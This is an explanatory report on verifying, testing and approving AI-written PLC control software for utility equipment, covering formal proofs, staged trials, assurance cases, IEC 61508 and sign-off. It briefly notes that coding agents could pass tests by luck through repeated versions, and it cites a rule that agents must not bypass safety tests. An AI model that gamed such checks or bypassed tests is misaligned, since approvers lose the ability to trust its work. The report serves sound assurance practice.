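The Spec2Control paper estimates that its tool saves 94% to 96% of the labour, but this leaves out the time for checking that the logic is right. The paper estimates that checking takes a median of 43 minutes per section with or without the tool, and that building a section by hand takes 86 to 128 minutes. With checking included, the tool reduces the total from 129–171 minutes to about 48, a saving of 63% to 72%. This is still a large saving, but most of the remaining time is review, which a utility shouldn't cut.

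In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the same 65 sections into Structured Text tasks and ran the resulting programs. With GPT-5.5, their system scored 65.4 out of 100 for agreement with a reference program's outputs. It averaged 52.2 across seven models, while the best of three earlier systems averaged 31.4. One task required a setting of 500 for low flow and 2,500 for a sensor fault, with the fault taking priority. A SemaPLC draft compiled but used 2,500 for both, and the error appeared only when the program ran.

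Tu and colleagues also found that the usual test set, 117 tasks from Agents4PLC, was unreliable. PLC engineers audited it and found faults in the expected answers to 43 tasks. Tu's team revised 53 tasks before using the set.

| Evaluation | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koziolek and colleagues | Main connections match a reviewed diagram | 98.6% |
| Tu and colleagues, small programs | At least 80% of formal properties proved | SemaPLC 82.1%, Agents4PLC 78.6% |
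| Tu and colleagues, whole projects | Sampled outputs agree with a reference program | SemaPLC 65.4, Agents4PLC 63.6 (out of 100) |
| Chen and colleagues | Every output agrees after every scan | Direct 84.4%, Agents4PLC 85.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated equipment completes the job | Direct 61.1%, Agents4PLC 52.9% |

The first row is for GPT-5 and the others are for GPT-5.5. The percentages can't be ranked because the tasks differ, but a vendor who quotes one should be able to explain which kind of success it measures. The robot maker KUKA already uses SemaPLC in internal projects, where it cut PLC development time by an average of 45%, according to the companies that built it. That figure does not measure how many faults reached the equipment.

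### Proving one property of Tool C

Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried, formal verification covers every possible input, but only for properties someone has written down. A good first property to verify for Tool C is that it never commands the breaker to open and close at the same time.

The core of the program could look like this, with the voltage V as a percentage of nominal. The upper threshold is now 101%, so the 2% rise from connecting the bank no longer triggers a disconnection. The example omits the discharge timer for brevity.

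```
IF V <= 98.0 THEN
    close_cmd := TRUE;
    open_cmd  := FALSE;
ELSIF V >= 101.0 THEN
    open_cmd  := TRUE;
    close_cmd := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

Both commands start as FALSE. Between the thresholds, the program leaves them unchanged. Property P is that close_cmd and open_cmd are never both TRUE at the end of a scan.

#### Bounded checking

In bounded checking, a tool translates the first k scans into one logical formula, and a solver searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks P.

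Suppose the coding agent had left out the two lines that set a command to FALSE. With k = 1, the solver finds no violation, because one voltage reading can't be both below 98% and above 101%. With k = 2, it finds a reading of 97% followed by one of 102%. The first reading sets close_cmd, and the second sets open_cmd while close_cmd is still TRUE. The engineer can use that sequence as a test.

For the correct program, the solver finds no counterexample at any k, but each check proves only that the first k scans are safe. With a 10-millisecond scan, a five-minute discharge timer takes 30,000 scans to run out.

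#### k-induction

k-induction extends the proof to every scan, however long the controller runs. It has two parts:

1. **Base case:** P holds after each of the first k scans from the starting state.
2. **Inductive step:** if P holds after any k scans in a row, it also holds after the next one.

For Tool C, k = 1 is enough. If T(s, s′) means that one scan takes the program from state s to state s′, the inductive step is:

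P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′)

For the base case, both commands start as FALSE and a single scan can set only one of them to TRUE, so P holds after the first scan. For the inductive step, assume at most one command is TRUE before a scan. The scan sets open_cmd to FALSE if the voltage is 98% or less, and close_cmd to FALSE if it is 101% or more, so in either case at most one command is TRUE afterward. Between those limits, neither command changes, so at most one is still TRUE. P therefore holds after every scan.

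The inductive step can fail even for a safe program, because it starts from any state that satisfies P, including ones the program can never reach. For example, a program may have two counters that count the same pulses and should switch on together. Their counts always agree when the program runs, but the proof may start from a state in which one reads 5 and the other 7. The tool then reports "unknown" until an engineer adds the fact that the counts are always equal, which the tool must also prove.

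P is also a weak property. Tool C with its original upper threshold of 99% satisfies it even while switching the bank back and forth all afternoon. To rule that out, the engineer needs a property that limits how often the bank switches and a model of how the voltage responds. Without that model, the checker can test voltages that swing wildly from scan to scan and make any controller appear to fail.

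### What the tools can verify

*ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a free tool that applies both methods to ladder diagrams. In tests on 241 versions of benchmark programs, the tool proved 127 safe, found violations in 90 and rejected 17 that used features it doesn't support. For the other seven, the proof held only if a calculation never exceeded the largest number the controller can store. A typical check took 0.03 seconds.

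The tool gave no wrong answers when checked against the final answer key, although the team had corrected one entry in the key after the tool's answer differed from it. That entry concerned an interlock between a motor's forward and reverse commands. The second rung reads the first command after the first rung has set it, so the order of the rungs makes the program safe. PLCverif, an independent verifier developed by CERN, gave the same answer as the tool on all 207 versions where the two could be compared.

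The tool also found a fault in a program that comes with a commercial controller board for stairwell lights. Pressing the button turns on the light's manual setting, but the next instruction reads the new value and turns the setting off again in the same scan. As a result, the button can never turn on the light, and this is not obvious from the diagram.

Dantas and colleagues wrote 217 of the 241 versions themselves, so the results may not apply to industrial code. ESBMC-PLC could accept only 115 (28%) of 413 programs from public projects on GitHub. It also proves only properties that each scan preserves, so it could not handle the two counters, although PLCverif could.

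Timers are especially hard to check, which matters because Tool C has to wait for its bank to discharge. In Tu and colleagues' work, the formal checker could not decide any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. ESBMC-PLC proved exact deadlines for single timers of up to 20 seconds, using an experimental option. With bounded checking alone, it took 32 seconds to cover 201 fixed-length scans, and it stopped after nine scans when their length could vary.

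The same team had earlier extended the approach to Structured Text in ESBMC-PLC+, which first converts the program to C, a general-purpose language. Their later tests suggest that this route is good at finding faults but poor at proving there are none. Of 128 ladder programs that the direct route had judged safe, the team could prove only two safe by checking a C version. The rate improved greatly once the team added facts about how the converter stores its variables, but few utility engineers could do that. A utility that wants proofs should probably ask the agent for a short ladder program, which its technicians can also read.

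Proving the wrong property can be worse than having no proof. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes two public collections of sabotaged water-system programs. The obvious property to check was an interlock between valves, and every sabotaged program satisfied it. The attackers had left the valve logic unchanged and added an infinite loop that would freeze the controller when a sensor reached a certain value. Checking that every scan finishes exposed the attacks. Tool C needs that property too, because a frozen controller can't support the voltage.

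### The gap between the model and the controller

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, and the deployed controller can differ from that model, for example in how large its numbers can be. A 16-bit controller stores whole numbers only up to 32,767, and a larger result wraps around to a wrong value.

Suppose Tool C stores voltage in units of 10 volts, so that 138 kV is 13,800. To calculate the percentage of nominal voltage, it multiplies by 100 and divides by 13,800. The product should be 1,380,000, but 16-bit arithmetic overflows and leaves 3,744. Dividing that by 13,800 and dropping the fraction gives 0. Tool C would therefore read a normal voltage as 0% and try to connect the bank. A proof that assumed integers of unlimited size would not detect this error.

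Modelling the number size alone creates the opposite problem, false alarms. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) checked 123 programs for 16-bit arithmetic errors while letting sensor inputs take any value. The tool raised alarms for 54 programs, all of them false because they relied on readings that no sensor could produce. A typical 10-bit input gives only values from 0 to 1,023. Once the model included such limits, all the false alarms disappeared. A utility should therefore give the checker the real ranges of Tool C's inputs, although a loose wire can still produce a false reading within the range.

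A proof about a timer also assumes that each scan takes a certain length of time, and the actual time can differ. In one ESBMC-PLC experiment, a single 40-millisecond scan in a program meant to run every 10 milliseconds stretched a proven limit of 50 milliseconds to 80. The extra 30 milliseconds would hardly affect a five-minute discharge timer, but it could matter for a program that has to act within a few cycles of alternating current.

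### From simulation to a supervised trial

Because of these differences, the utility needs to test the program under increasingly realistic operating conditions. If Tool C performed a safety function, its safety integrity level would also limit how often it could be allowed to fail.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Usual reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong thresholds, repeated switching, missed feedback | It is cheap, and a clean result looks convincing |
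| Hardware in the loop | Number limits, real scan times, wrongly scaled inputs | The utility has no test laboratory |
| Shadow running | Noisy or missing readings, situations nobody simulated | The next stage puts equipment at risk |
| Supervised trial | Real breaker behaviour and the real voltage response | Nothing goes wrong for a few weeks |

#### Simulation

In simulation, Tool C runs on an ordinary computer with a model of the substation. The model has to respond to Tool C's commands, as PLCWorld's machines do. With the original thresholds of 98% and 99%, the repeated switching appears within seconds.

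The tester should also vary the simulated grid, because a fix that works under normal conditions can fail under others. The new upper threshold of 101% works for a 2% voltage step, which assumes a short-circuit capacity of 3,000 MVA. If a transmission line is out of service and the capacity drops to 1,500 MVA, the step doubles to 4%. The voltage then jumps from 98% to 102%, Tool C disconnects the bank, and the repeated switching starts again.

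Other useful test cases include a breaker that sticks, a position contact that never changes, a frozen voltage reading, and a power failure while the discharge timer is running. The simulation can't reveal errors in its own model of the substation.

#### Hardware in the loop

In this test, the program runs on the same model of PLC that will go into the substation. A simulator calculates the grid's voltage in real time and feeds it to the PLC's input terminals, and the PLC's outputs operate a simulated breaker. The test uses the vendor's compiler and the PLC's real scan time and number format. It would catch the 16-bit error at once, because Tool C would try to connect the bank at normal voltage.

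It can also show what happens when the PLC restarts halfway through a discharge. If the timer resets to zero and counts as finished, Tool C could reconnect a charged bank.

A utility that can't afford a full grid simulator can test programs on a spare PLC with an adjustable voltage source and a few switches. This setup costs much less and would still catch many of these errors, although someone has to adjust the voltage by hand.

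#### Shadow running

In shadow running, Tool C receives live readings from the substation, but its outputs are disconnected. The existing controller, or an operator, keeps switching the bank, and engineers compare Tool C's decisions with what happened. They can start by feeding it old recordings and comparing its outputs with the record, which *Trace2ST* (2026) calls replay. *Trace2ST* also uses probe traces, which are recordings designed to trigger rare behaviour. Probe traces are worth copying because a month of mild weather may never bring the voltage near a threshold, and a program that did nothing would match that month's record.

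A less obvious weakness of shadow running is that the grid doesn't respond to Tool C's commands. Suppose Tool C still has its faulty thresholds of 98% and 99%, and the old controller connects the bank at 97%. When the voltage falls to 98%, Tool C issues a connect command, which has no effect. At 97% the old controller connects the bank, and the voltage rises to 99%. Tool C disconnects only above 99%, so it issues no further command. The log shows that Tool C would have acted slightly earlier, which looks like an improvement. In real control, the same program would switch the bank on and off all afternoon, so shadow running can't replace a simulation that responds to the controller.

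#### Supervised trial

In the last stage, Tool C operates the real bank under strict limits. The utility should choose a season when the grid can do without the bank, and give a technician the authority to disconnect the controller. A separate device that Tool C can't override should block reconnection until the bank has discharged and stop the switching after, say, four operations in a day. The protective relays stay in service throughout.

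The trial measures how long the breaker actually takes to operate and how much the voltage changes. If the planners expected a 2% step and the first connection produces 3%, the gap between the thresholds is too narrow, and the technician should stop the trial even though nothing has broken.

It can't show how Tool C behaves in conditions that don't occur, such as a July heat wave with a line out of service. Some quiet weeks in April are weak evidence of how the tool would behave in those conditions, so the utility will have to rely on the earlier stages for that evidence.

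In SemaPLC, any edit to a program cancels all its earlier results. This rule suits Tool C, because engineers will be tempted to adjust a threshold during the trial and carry on. If the technician raises the upper threshold from 101% to 102%, the new version should go back to simulation, where rerunning the weak-grid case takes only a few minutes.

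## Assembling the evidence and deciding on approval

After its trial, Tool C has a proof, several sets of test results and a few weeks of service at a real substation. None of these is enough by itself. Someone has to judge whether together they justify letting the controller run unattended, and someone has to take responsibility for that judgment.

### An assurance case for Tool C

Engineers often set out this reasoning in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its main parts as claims about the system, evidence that establishes relevant facts, and arguments that explain why those facts support the claims. An assurance case also includes assumptions and doubts, which specialists call defeaters.

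"Tool C is safe" is too vague to check. A more useful top claim is that version 3 of the program, on the tested PLC model at this substation, can switch the 60 MVAR bank without endangering people or damaging equipment, as long as the short-circuit capacity stays above 2,500 MVA.

The 2,500 MVA minimum comes from the 3% gap between Tool C's thresholds. Connecting the bank must raise the voltage by less than that gap. Since ΔV/V ≈ Q/S, the capacity must exceed 60/0.03 = 2,000 MVA. A minimum of 2,500 MVA keeps the rise to about 2.4%, which leaves some margin.

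Four smaller claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C never tells the breaker to open and close at once | Proof by k-induction, hardware-in-the-loop tests | The compiler preserves the program's logic | The proof covers a model of the program |
| Tool C never reconnects a charged bank | Tests with a stuck breaker and a restart, plus a separate blocking device | The bank discharges within five minutes | The position contact may show "open" too early |
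| Tool C does not switch the bank back and forth | Simulations of strong and weak grids, the voltage step measured in the trial | The capacity stays above 2,500 MVA | A line outage may weaken the grid |
| The substation runs the version that engineers tested | Signature check on site | Nobody can load an unsigned program | A technician may adjust a threshold by hand |

The argument is that these claims cover every way Tool C could do harm. However, a controller that never connected the bank would satisfy all of them but would not support the voltage. The case therefore needs a further claim, backed by its own tests, that Tool C connects the bank when the voltage falls to 98%.

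### Looking for reasons to say no

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, therefore calls for a systematic search for doubts. One method is to write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim.

An engineer could try to argue that Tool C will reconnect a charged bank. Suppose the breaker's position contact is stuck at "open" while the breaker is closed. Tool C orders the breaker to open, reads the contact and starts the discharge timer at once. If the breaker is slow to move, the timer runs out before the bank has discharged. The blocking device would make the same mistake if it used the same contact, so it should start its own timer when current stops flowing to the bank. The engineer has found a design fault that ordinary tests could easily have missed, because most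 testers would simulate a working contact.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for recording such doubts. The record should show how someone found the doubt, which version of the system it concerns, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. Dismissed doubts are worth keeping too, because the next reviewer may well raise them again. Gohar and colleagues tried their format on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users. A small utility could keep much the same record in a spreadsheet.

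Some methods also count doubts. A team that has resolved five of its seven listed doubts writes 5|7. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this count does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. The remaining two could be trivial or fatal, and a team can improve its score by inventing easy doubts. It is better to use the list to require that someone explicitly accept each unresolved doubt before the case is complete. For Tool C, one such doubt would be that planners may retire a nearby line in five years and weaken the grid. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this kind of doubt contextual, because it comes from outside the system, and suggests monitoring in operation as one way to manage it.

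### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The failure range depends on how often the safety function has to act:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
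| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

These figures apply to a whole safety function, including its sensors and switches, and engineers calculate them mainly from random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, and a faulty program fails whenever the triggering conditions occur. The standard therefore requires more rigorous development and checking at each higher level instead of a measured failure rate for the code.

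Tool C need not be a safety function at all if the blocking device does that job. IEC 61508 then limits how much credit the ordinary controller can get. The utility may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the blocking device meets SIL 2, it fails less than once in 100 occasions. Together they would reconnect a charged bank at most about once in 10 million hours, or 1,100 years:

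10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. If they share a position contact, one stuck contact could defeat both, and the real figure could be far worse. The design also means that Tool C does not have to meet a requirement that no AI-written program could meet by testing alone.

### What failure-free tests can prove

Suppose a program fails in a proportion p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

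(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a program passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A utility therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Three hundred trials would be too few, because a program that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing them all.

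The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, where SIL 3 begins, takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. Twenty identical substations running at the same time would still need 171 years. Testing can support a modest claim about Tool C, but evidence that failures are very rare has to come from proofs, simple design and separate protection.

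Even the modest claim requires representative trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each kind of test case must appear as often as it would in real operation. Tests full of stuck breakers and frozen sensors are excellent for finding faults, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. For Tool C, engineers could draw simulated days at random from several years of substation records and run them overnight. On the real bank, with two connections a day, 3,000 trials would take about four years.

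The trials must also be independent. With a 10-millisecond scan, Tool C completes about 259 million scans in a month, but nearly all of them repeat the conditions of the previous scan. A month of mild weather may provide only a few dozen useful trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a safety system at a nuclear plant and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their method includes doubt about independence in the calculation.

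Reviewers also bring prior beliefs, such as confidence in a careful development process. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers a collection of such beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst prediction. A utility is unlikely to do this mathematics for a capacitor bank, but it can apply the principle by asking whether a sceptical colleague would reach the same decision from the same tests.

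Coding agents can produce new versions with so little effort that a faulty one may eventually pass testing by luck. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If an agent submits 20 different versions of that quality, each with fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The approver therefore needs to know how many versions failed before this one passed. After a failure and a fix, the count of passed trials should restart from zero.

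#### The alarm fault of 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, involved a rare fault in human-written software. That afternoon, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working with no notification. Two processes had tried to change the same data at almost the same time, which sent the program into an endless loop. For more than an hour, as power lines failed, operators relied on an alarm system that had stopped. Other things also went wrong, including overloaded lines that sagged into trees, but working alarms would have given operators a much better chance to respond.

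General Electric, which supplied the software, later said that it had run for more than three million hours in total without triggering the fault. By the 3/n rule, that record supports an upper bound of about one failure per million hours. At that rate, a single site would have one failure in 114 years, but 100 sites would together have almost one a year, so even this long record did not rule out the fault.

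The fault is evidence against trusting code because a person wrote it and it has run for years, and against trusting an AI-written program after a few good weeks. In 2003, a simple separate monitor to warn operators when the alarm program stopped would have helped. For Tool C, SCADA should likewise raise an alarm if the controller stops reporting.

### When several checks share one mistake

Suppose three checks each miss one fault in ten. All three miss only one fault in 1,000 if they fail independently, but if they share a misunderstanding, they may all miss the same one in ten, and the second and third checks then catch nothing the first missed. In PLCWorld, the same misreading of a sensor signal appeared in both a generated program and the properties used to verify it.

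Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, describe a coding assistant for the car-parts maker Aumovio, with a checking tool that developers can run on any code. They separated checking from writing partly because a generator and a checker from the same model family may both miss the same defect.

Their results also show how a checker can give a false impression. Under one set of C coding rules, the best model's functions averaged 1.22 violations each, compared with 2.45 for code that Aumovio's engineers had already shipped. The models repeated safety checks in every function, which improved their scores. Human engineers often left out a check because another part of the program had already made it, but the checker couldn't detect that. Nobody compiled or ran the generated functions for this comparison, so it is weak evidence of which code was safer.

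Using different people does not fully solve the problem either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People get some hard problems wrong in similar ways.

The most valuable checks on Tool C therefore use different methods. An engineer writes the required properties from the wiring drawings, a solver looks for violations, and a technician measures the actual voltage step. The measurement can't repeat the model's misreading of a signal name. The same model may find some slips if asked to review the code, write the tests and summarise the results, but the approver should count all three together as roughly one check.

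### Whether a coding model is an unqualified tool

IEC 61508 also sorts development tools by how their faults could affect the finished system:

| Class | What a fault in the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the running program, because the tool's output does not contribute to it | A text editor with no code-generating features |
| T2 | Fail to reveal an error, but not introduce one | A static analysis scanner |
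| T3 | Introduce an error into the running program | A compiler |

On a plain reading, a coding model is a T3 tool because its output becomes the program. The standard asks for evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A compiler maker can provide this because the programming language's definition fixes what each valid program should do. But no document defines which program a model should write when an engineer asks for a capacitor controller. The model may also produce different code for the same request, and its vendor may replace it. By this argument, a utility can never qualify the model and so can't use its code in a safety function.

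An AI model could be treated like a human programmer, whom nobody qualifies as a tool. The standard deals with programmers' mistakes by requiring competent people to review, analyse and test their code, and those people can do the same with a model's output. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes a similar choice in the car and aviation industries, where engineers can either verify what a tool produces or use a qualified tool. The user bears full responsibility for qualification, which covers only a specific application, so an AI company could not sell a model as qualified for every purpose.

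*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the reply. The researchers had Claude write Java controllers for two robots and an underwater vehicle, then automatically translated the code into formal models for three different verifiers. None of 30 single attempts passed every check. When the model received the verifiers' results and tried again, all 15 runs passed within two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the researchers showed the model only whether the code compiled and translated properly, and every run ended with a program that failed at least one verifier. The assurance came from the verification, because the model's skill alone was not enough.

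The experiment also shows that trusting the code requires trusting other tools. Wei and colleagues have not qualified the software that translates Java into formal models, so a translation mistake could produce a valid proof about the wrong program. They say that certification would also need validated requirements, independence, configuration management and a review of the assurance case. The three controllers were of a similar type, and one model family wrote all of them.

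The reply is convincing for a program as short as Tool C, because an engineer can read every line and a technician can test the result on the real controller. When a T3 tool lacks evidence of conformity, IEC 61508 allows the owner to instead take effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults might cause. The blocking device is one such measure. The vendor's PLC compiler is still a T3 tool and needs its own evidence.

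The objection is valid again when the checks become a formality. If a model writes 20,000 lines and the utility's only reviewer skims them, the utility is relying on the model after all. A human programmer who wrote those lines would at least have understood them at the time and could answer questions about them.

### Three positions on control software

Some engineers would keep AI-written code out of control functions altogether. Testing can't exclude rare faults, and proofs cover only the properties that someone thought of, so both may miss the most dangerous mistake. Writing the program by hand also forces an engineer to learn what the equipment does, which helps when something breaks. If many utilities use the same few models, their controllers may share faults that no single utility can see. These engineers also argue that the benefit is small, since an experienced engineer might need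 only two weeks to write a capacitor controller, and vendors sell controllers with long service records. They conclude that saving two weeks of work doesn't justify the risk on equipment that may run for 15 years.

Others would judge the code by evidence, whoever or whatever wrote it. The arguments for technology-neutral rules apply here too, and human programmers introduced the 2003 alarm fault. A ban would also be hard to enforce on vendors, who may not reveal how they wrote their firmware. Strict evidence requirements would catch a bad program from either source, while a rule based on authorship could reject a proven program because a model wrote it and still admit unproven code from a contractor.

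Advocates of wider use point out that refusing approval leaves the old controller in place with its known flaws. The NCSC's judgment that human-written software is consistently vulnerable applies to that controller too. Suppose the bank connects twice a day and the old controller reconnects it too early once in 200 times, causing three to four dangerous events a year. If Tool C has passed 3,000 representative trials, the 95% upper bound is less than one a year. An approver who demands near-perfection from the new program and nothing from the old one may leave people in greater danger. Stewart and colleagues also treat failure to deploy AI as having consequences.

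The comparison with the old controller is right, but it should include all the options. The utility could fit the blocking device to the old controller next week, whoever writes the replacement, and that might remove most of the danger. The case for accepting Tool C on weaker evidence holds only if nobody can fix the known flaw soon by simpler means. It must also account for new kinds of failure, because a program that is better on average could still disable 20 banks at once.

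The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could establish. One is how often AI-written and human-written control programs fail in service after passing the same checks. The main evaluations of PLC code compare models with reference programs, not with engineers under the same conditions. Another is how often programs from different models fail on the same inputs. If they rarely do, a utility can use one model to check another, and there is less reason to worry about faults shared between utilities. Utilities also need to know how well their engineers understand programs they approved but did not write. A simple trial would give engineers faulty controllers and compare how long they take to find the fault in hand-written and AI-written programs.

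If AI-written programs failed more often than human-written ones after passing the same checks, the checks would be missing something, and the case for keeping AI-written code out would be much stronger. Otherwise, the exclusion would be hard to justify.

Until such results exist, judging by evidence is the best general rule, provided the utility demands more evidence as the potential harm grows and does not count the same check twice. Exclusion is still better where a program is the only protection against a serious accident and nobody can show that it meets the required failure rate. Delay does less harm there than a wrong approval, unless the existing protection is known to be failing.

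### Who signs

Four people should sign the case for Tool C. The engineer who directed the coding agent confirms that the record is complete. A reviewer who did not write the prompts confirms that the evidence supports the claims. The substation operations manager confirms that crews can work within the conditions. A named approver accepts the remaining doubts and authorises the program. The AI model can help draft the case, but it can't be held accountable for the decision.

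The approver needs to be independent of the builder because someone who has spent months on a project tends to blame an odd result on the test. The approver also needs the power to refuse, so they should not report to a manager whose deadline depends on approval. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the danger increases, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. A cooperative with two engineers could exchange reviews with a neighbouring cooperative. The outside reviewer would have to learn the substation, but would probably be more critical than a colleague who shares the builder's office and backlog.

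An auditor who arrives three years later should be able to reconstruct the decision without interviewing anyone. For Tool C, the record should contain:

- the signed program file, the PLC model and the compiler version;
- the requirements and required properties, with the name of the person who wrote them;
- the AI model's name and version, the prompts and the files it received;
- the original output of every check, including those that earlier versions failed;
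- each doubt, with the reason for resolving or accepting it;
- the decision, its conditions, the date and the signatures.

Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging much of the technical material. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) argues that coding tools should export this kind of evidence as a bundle, and that agents must not bypass timing, safety or hardware tests. Automatic export would help small utilities, but a person would still need to compare the bundle with the original results.

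People should keep the record as they work. Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, warns that NERC auditors have learned to tell real records from explanations reconstructed later. Swidey has a commercial interest and is writing about AI tools that monitor networks, but his warning applies equally to the reasons behind Tool C's thresholds.

### New York's inventory of AI use

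New York is an early example of how a regulator may supervise this kind of decision. On September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include false outputs, cyberattacks and a "growing dependency" on the technology.

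Further reports are due twice a year and must state whether each use involves classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also bring risks. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

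Such an inventory could miss AI-written code. Utility Dive quotes a definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this could cover Tool B, which recommends switching steps, and even Tool C, which decides when to connect the bank. The federal definition that Stewart and colleagues quote opens with almost the same words but adds that such a system turns what it perceives into models and uses them to draw inferences. On that reading, neither tool counts as AI. The coding agent clearly does, so a utility could list "coding assistant, generative AI" without mentioning the substations that run the agent's programs.

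A utility can close this gap voluntarily by listing the operational programs each coding agent has written, where they run and who approved them. The commission would then see where AI has influenced equipment without having to decide what counts as an AI system. It could also use the inventory to choose which assurance cases to request, though the inventory can't show that any of the programs is safe.

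### The decisions on Tools A, B and C

| | Decision | Main conditions | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Approve | Read-only access to the needed columns, restricted connections, review by a second person | Unexplained differences from past reports, or a need to write to operational systems |
| Tool B | Approve for planned work, refuse for real-time use | The draft shows the age of its data, and a second operator checks every step against the live display | Any dangerous step in the acceptance tests, or operators who skip the check |
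| Tool C | Approve a supervised trial first, then unattended service at one substation | Separate blocking device, enough short-circuit capacity, an alarm if the controller stops | Nobody can explain the program, or all the evidence depends on one model |

Tool A is the easy decision, because the utility can correct a wrong report. The head of the department that files the reports can approve the tool once a reviewer has signed. A page listing the claims, the checks and the remaining doubts is enough, and a full assurance case is unnecessary.

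For Tool B, engineers can run the program on past planned jobs and have experienced operators examine every draft. If 300 representative jobs produce no dangerous step, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous drafts is still 1%. A utility that drafts 500 sets of instructions a year could then expect up to five dangerous drafts, and the operators would have to catch every one. The check against the live display is therefore part of the safety case and has to appear in the operators' procedures. The utility should also test the check, for example by putting a known error in a practice draft during training.

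In a storm, data goes out of date faster, the second operator is busy, and operators are most tempted to trust the draft. The approver should refuse real-time use until the utility has shown that operators still find errors under that pressure. The utility loses little from a refusal, because operators can keep writing urgent instructions by hand.

Tool C needs two approvals. The first allows the supervised trial and depends on the proof, the simulations and the hardware tests. The second allows unattended service and also depends on the voltage step measured in the trial. The approver should refuse the second approval if the measured step leaves too little margin or the bank operates even once without an explanation. When planned outages would take the short-circuit capacity below 2,500 MVA, the control centre should block automatic switching and operate the bank by hand.

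If the blocking device is missing, the approver should refuse Tool C outright, regardless of price or schedule. Only the program would then prevent a charged bank from being reconnected, and no realistic amount of testing could show that it fails rarely enough. If the old controller is dangerous, the utility should take it out of automatic service while installing the blocking device.

Approval for one substation does not extend to the other 20. Each site has its own short-circuit capacity, and every copy of the controller would have the same faults, so the wider rollout needs its own assurance case. The approver could reasonably ask for a full summer of service at the first site and for a different controller design at some of the others.

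## Releasing, updating and withdrawing the software

An approval covers one version of a program on one device under stated conditions. The release has to install exactly that version on that device. Afterwards, someone has to notice when the program, the device or the conditions change.

### From reviewed code to an installed file

Engineers review source code, but Tool C's PLC runs a compiled file. If an engineer compiles an old copy by mistake, or an attacker tampers with the compiler, the installed program won't match the reviewed code, and nobody can tell by looking at the compiled file.

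A reproducible build guards against this. Two people who compile the same code with the same tools and settings get bit-for-bit identical files. *Lila* (2026) describes the goal as a verifiable link between source code and compiled output. For Tool C, a second engineer compiles the approved code on another computer and compares the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducibility benefits users only if independent people compare the results.

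The files may differ for harmless reasons. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists timestamps, folder names, file order and embedded random values among the common causes. Open-source developers have tools to remove these differences, but a PLC vendor's compiler may stamp the date into every file with no option to turn that off. According to *Kettle* (2026), one component that varies breaks the guarantee for the whole chain. In that case, the utility should compile Tool C once on a computer that no agent can use, test that file, and install the same file without recompiling it.

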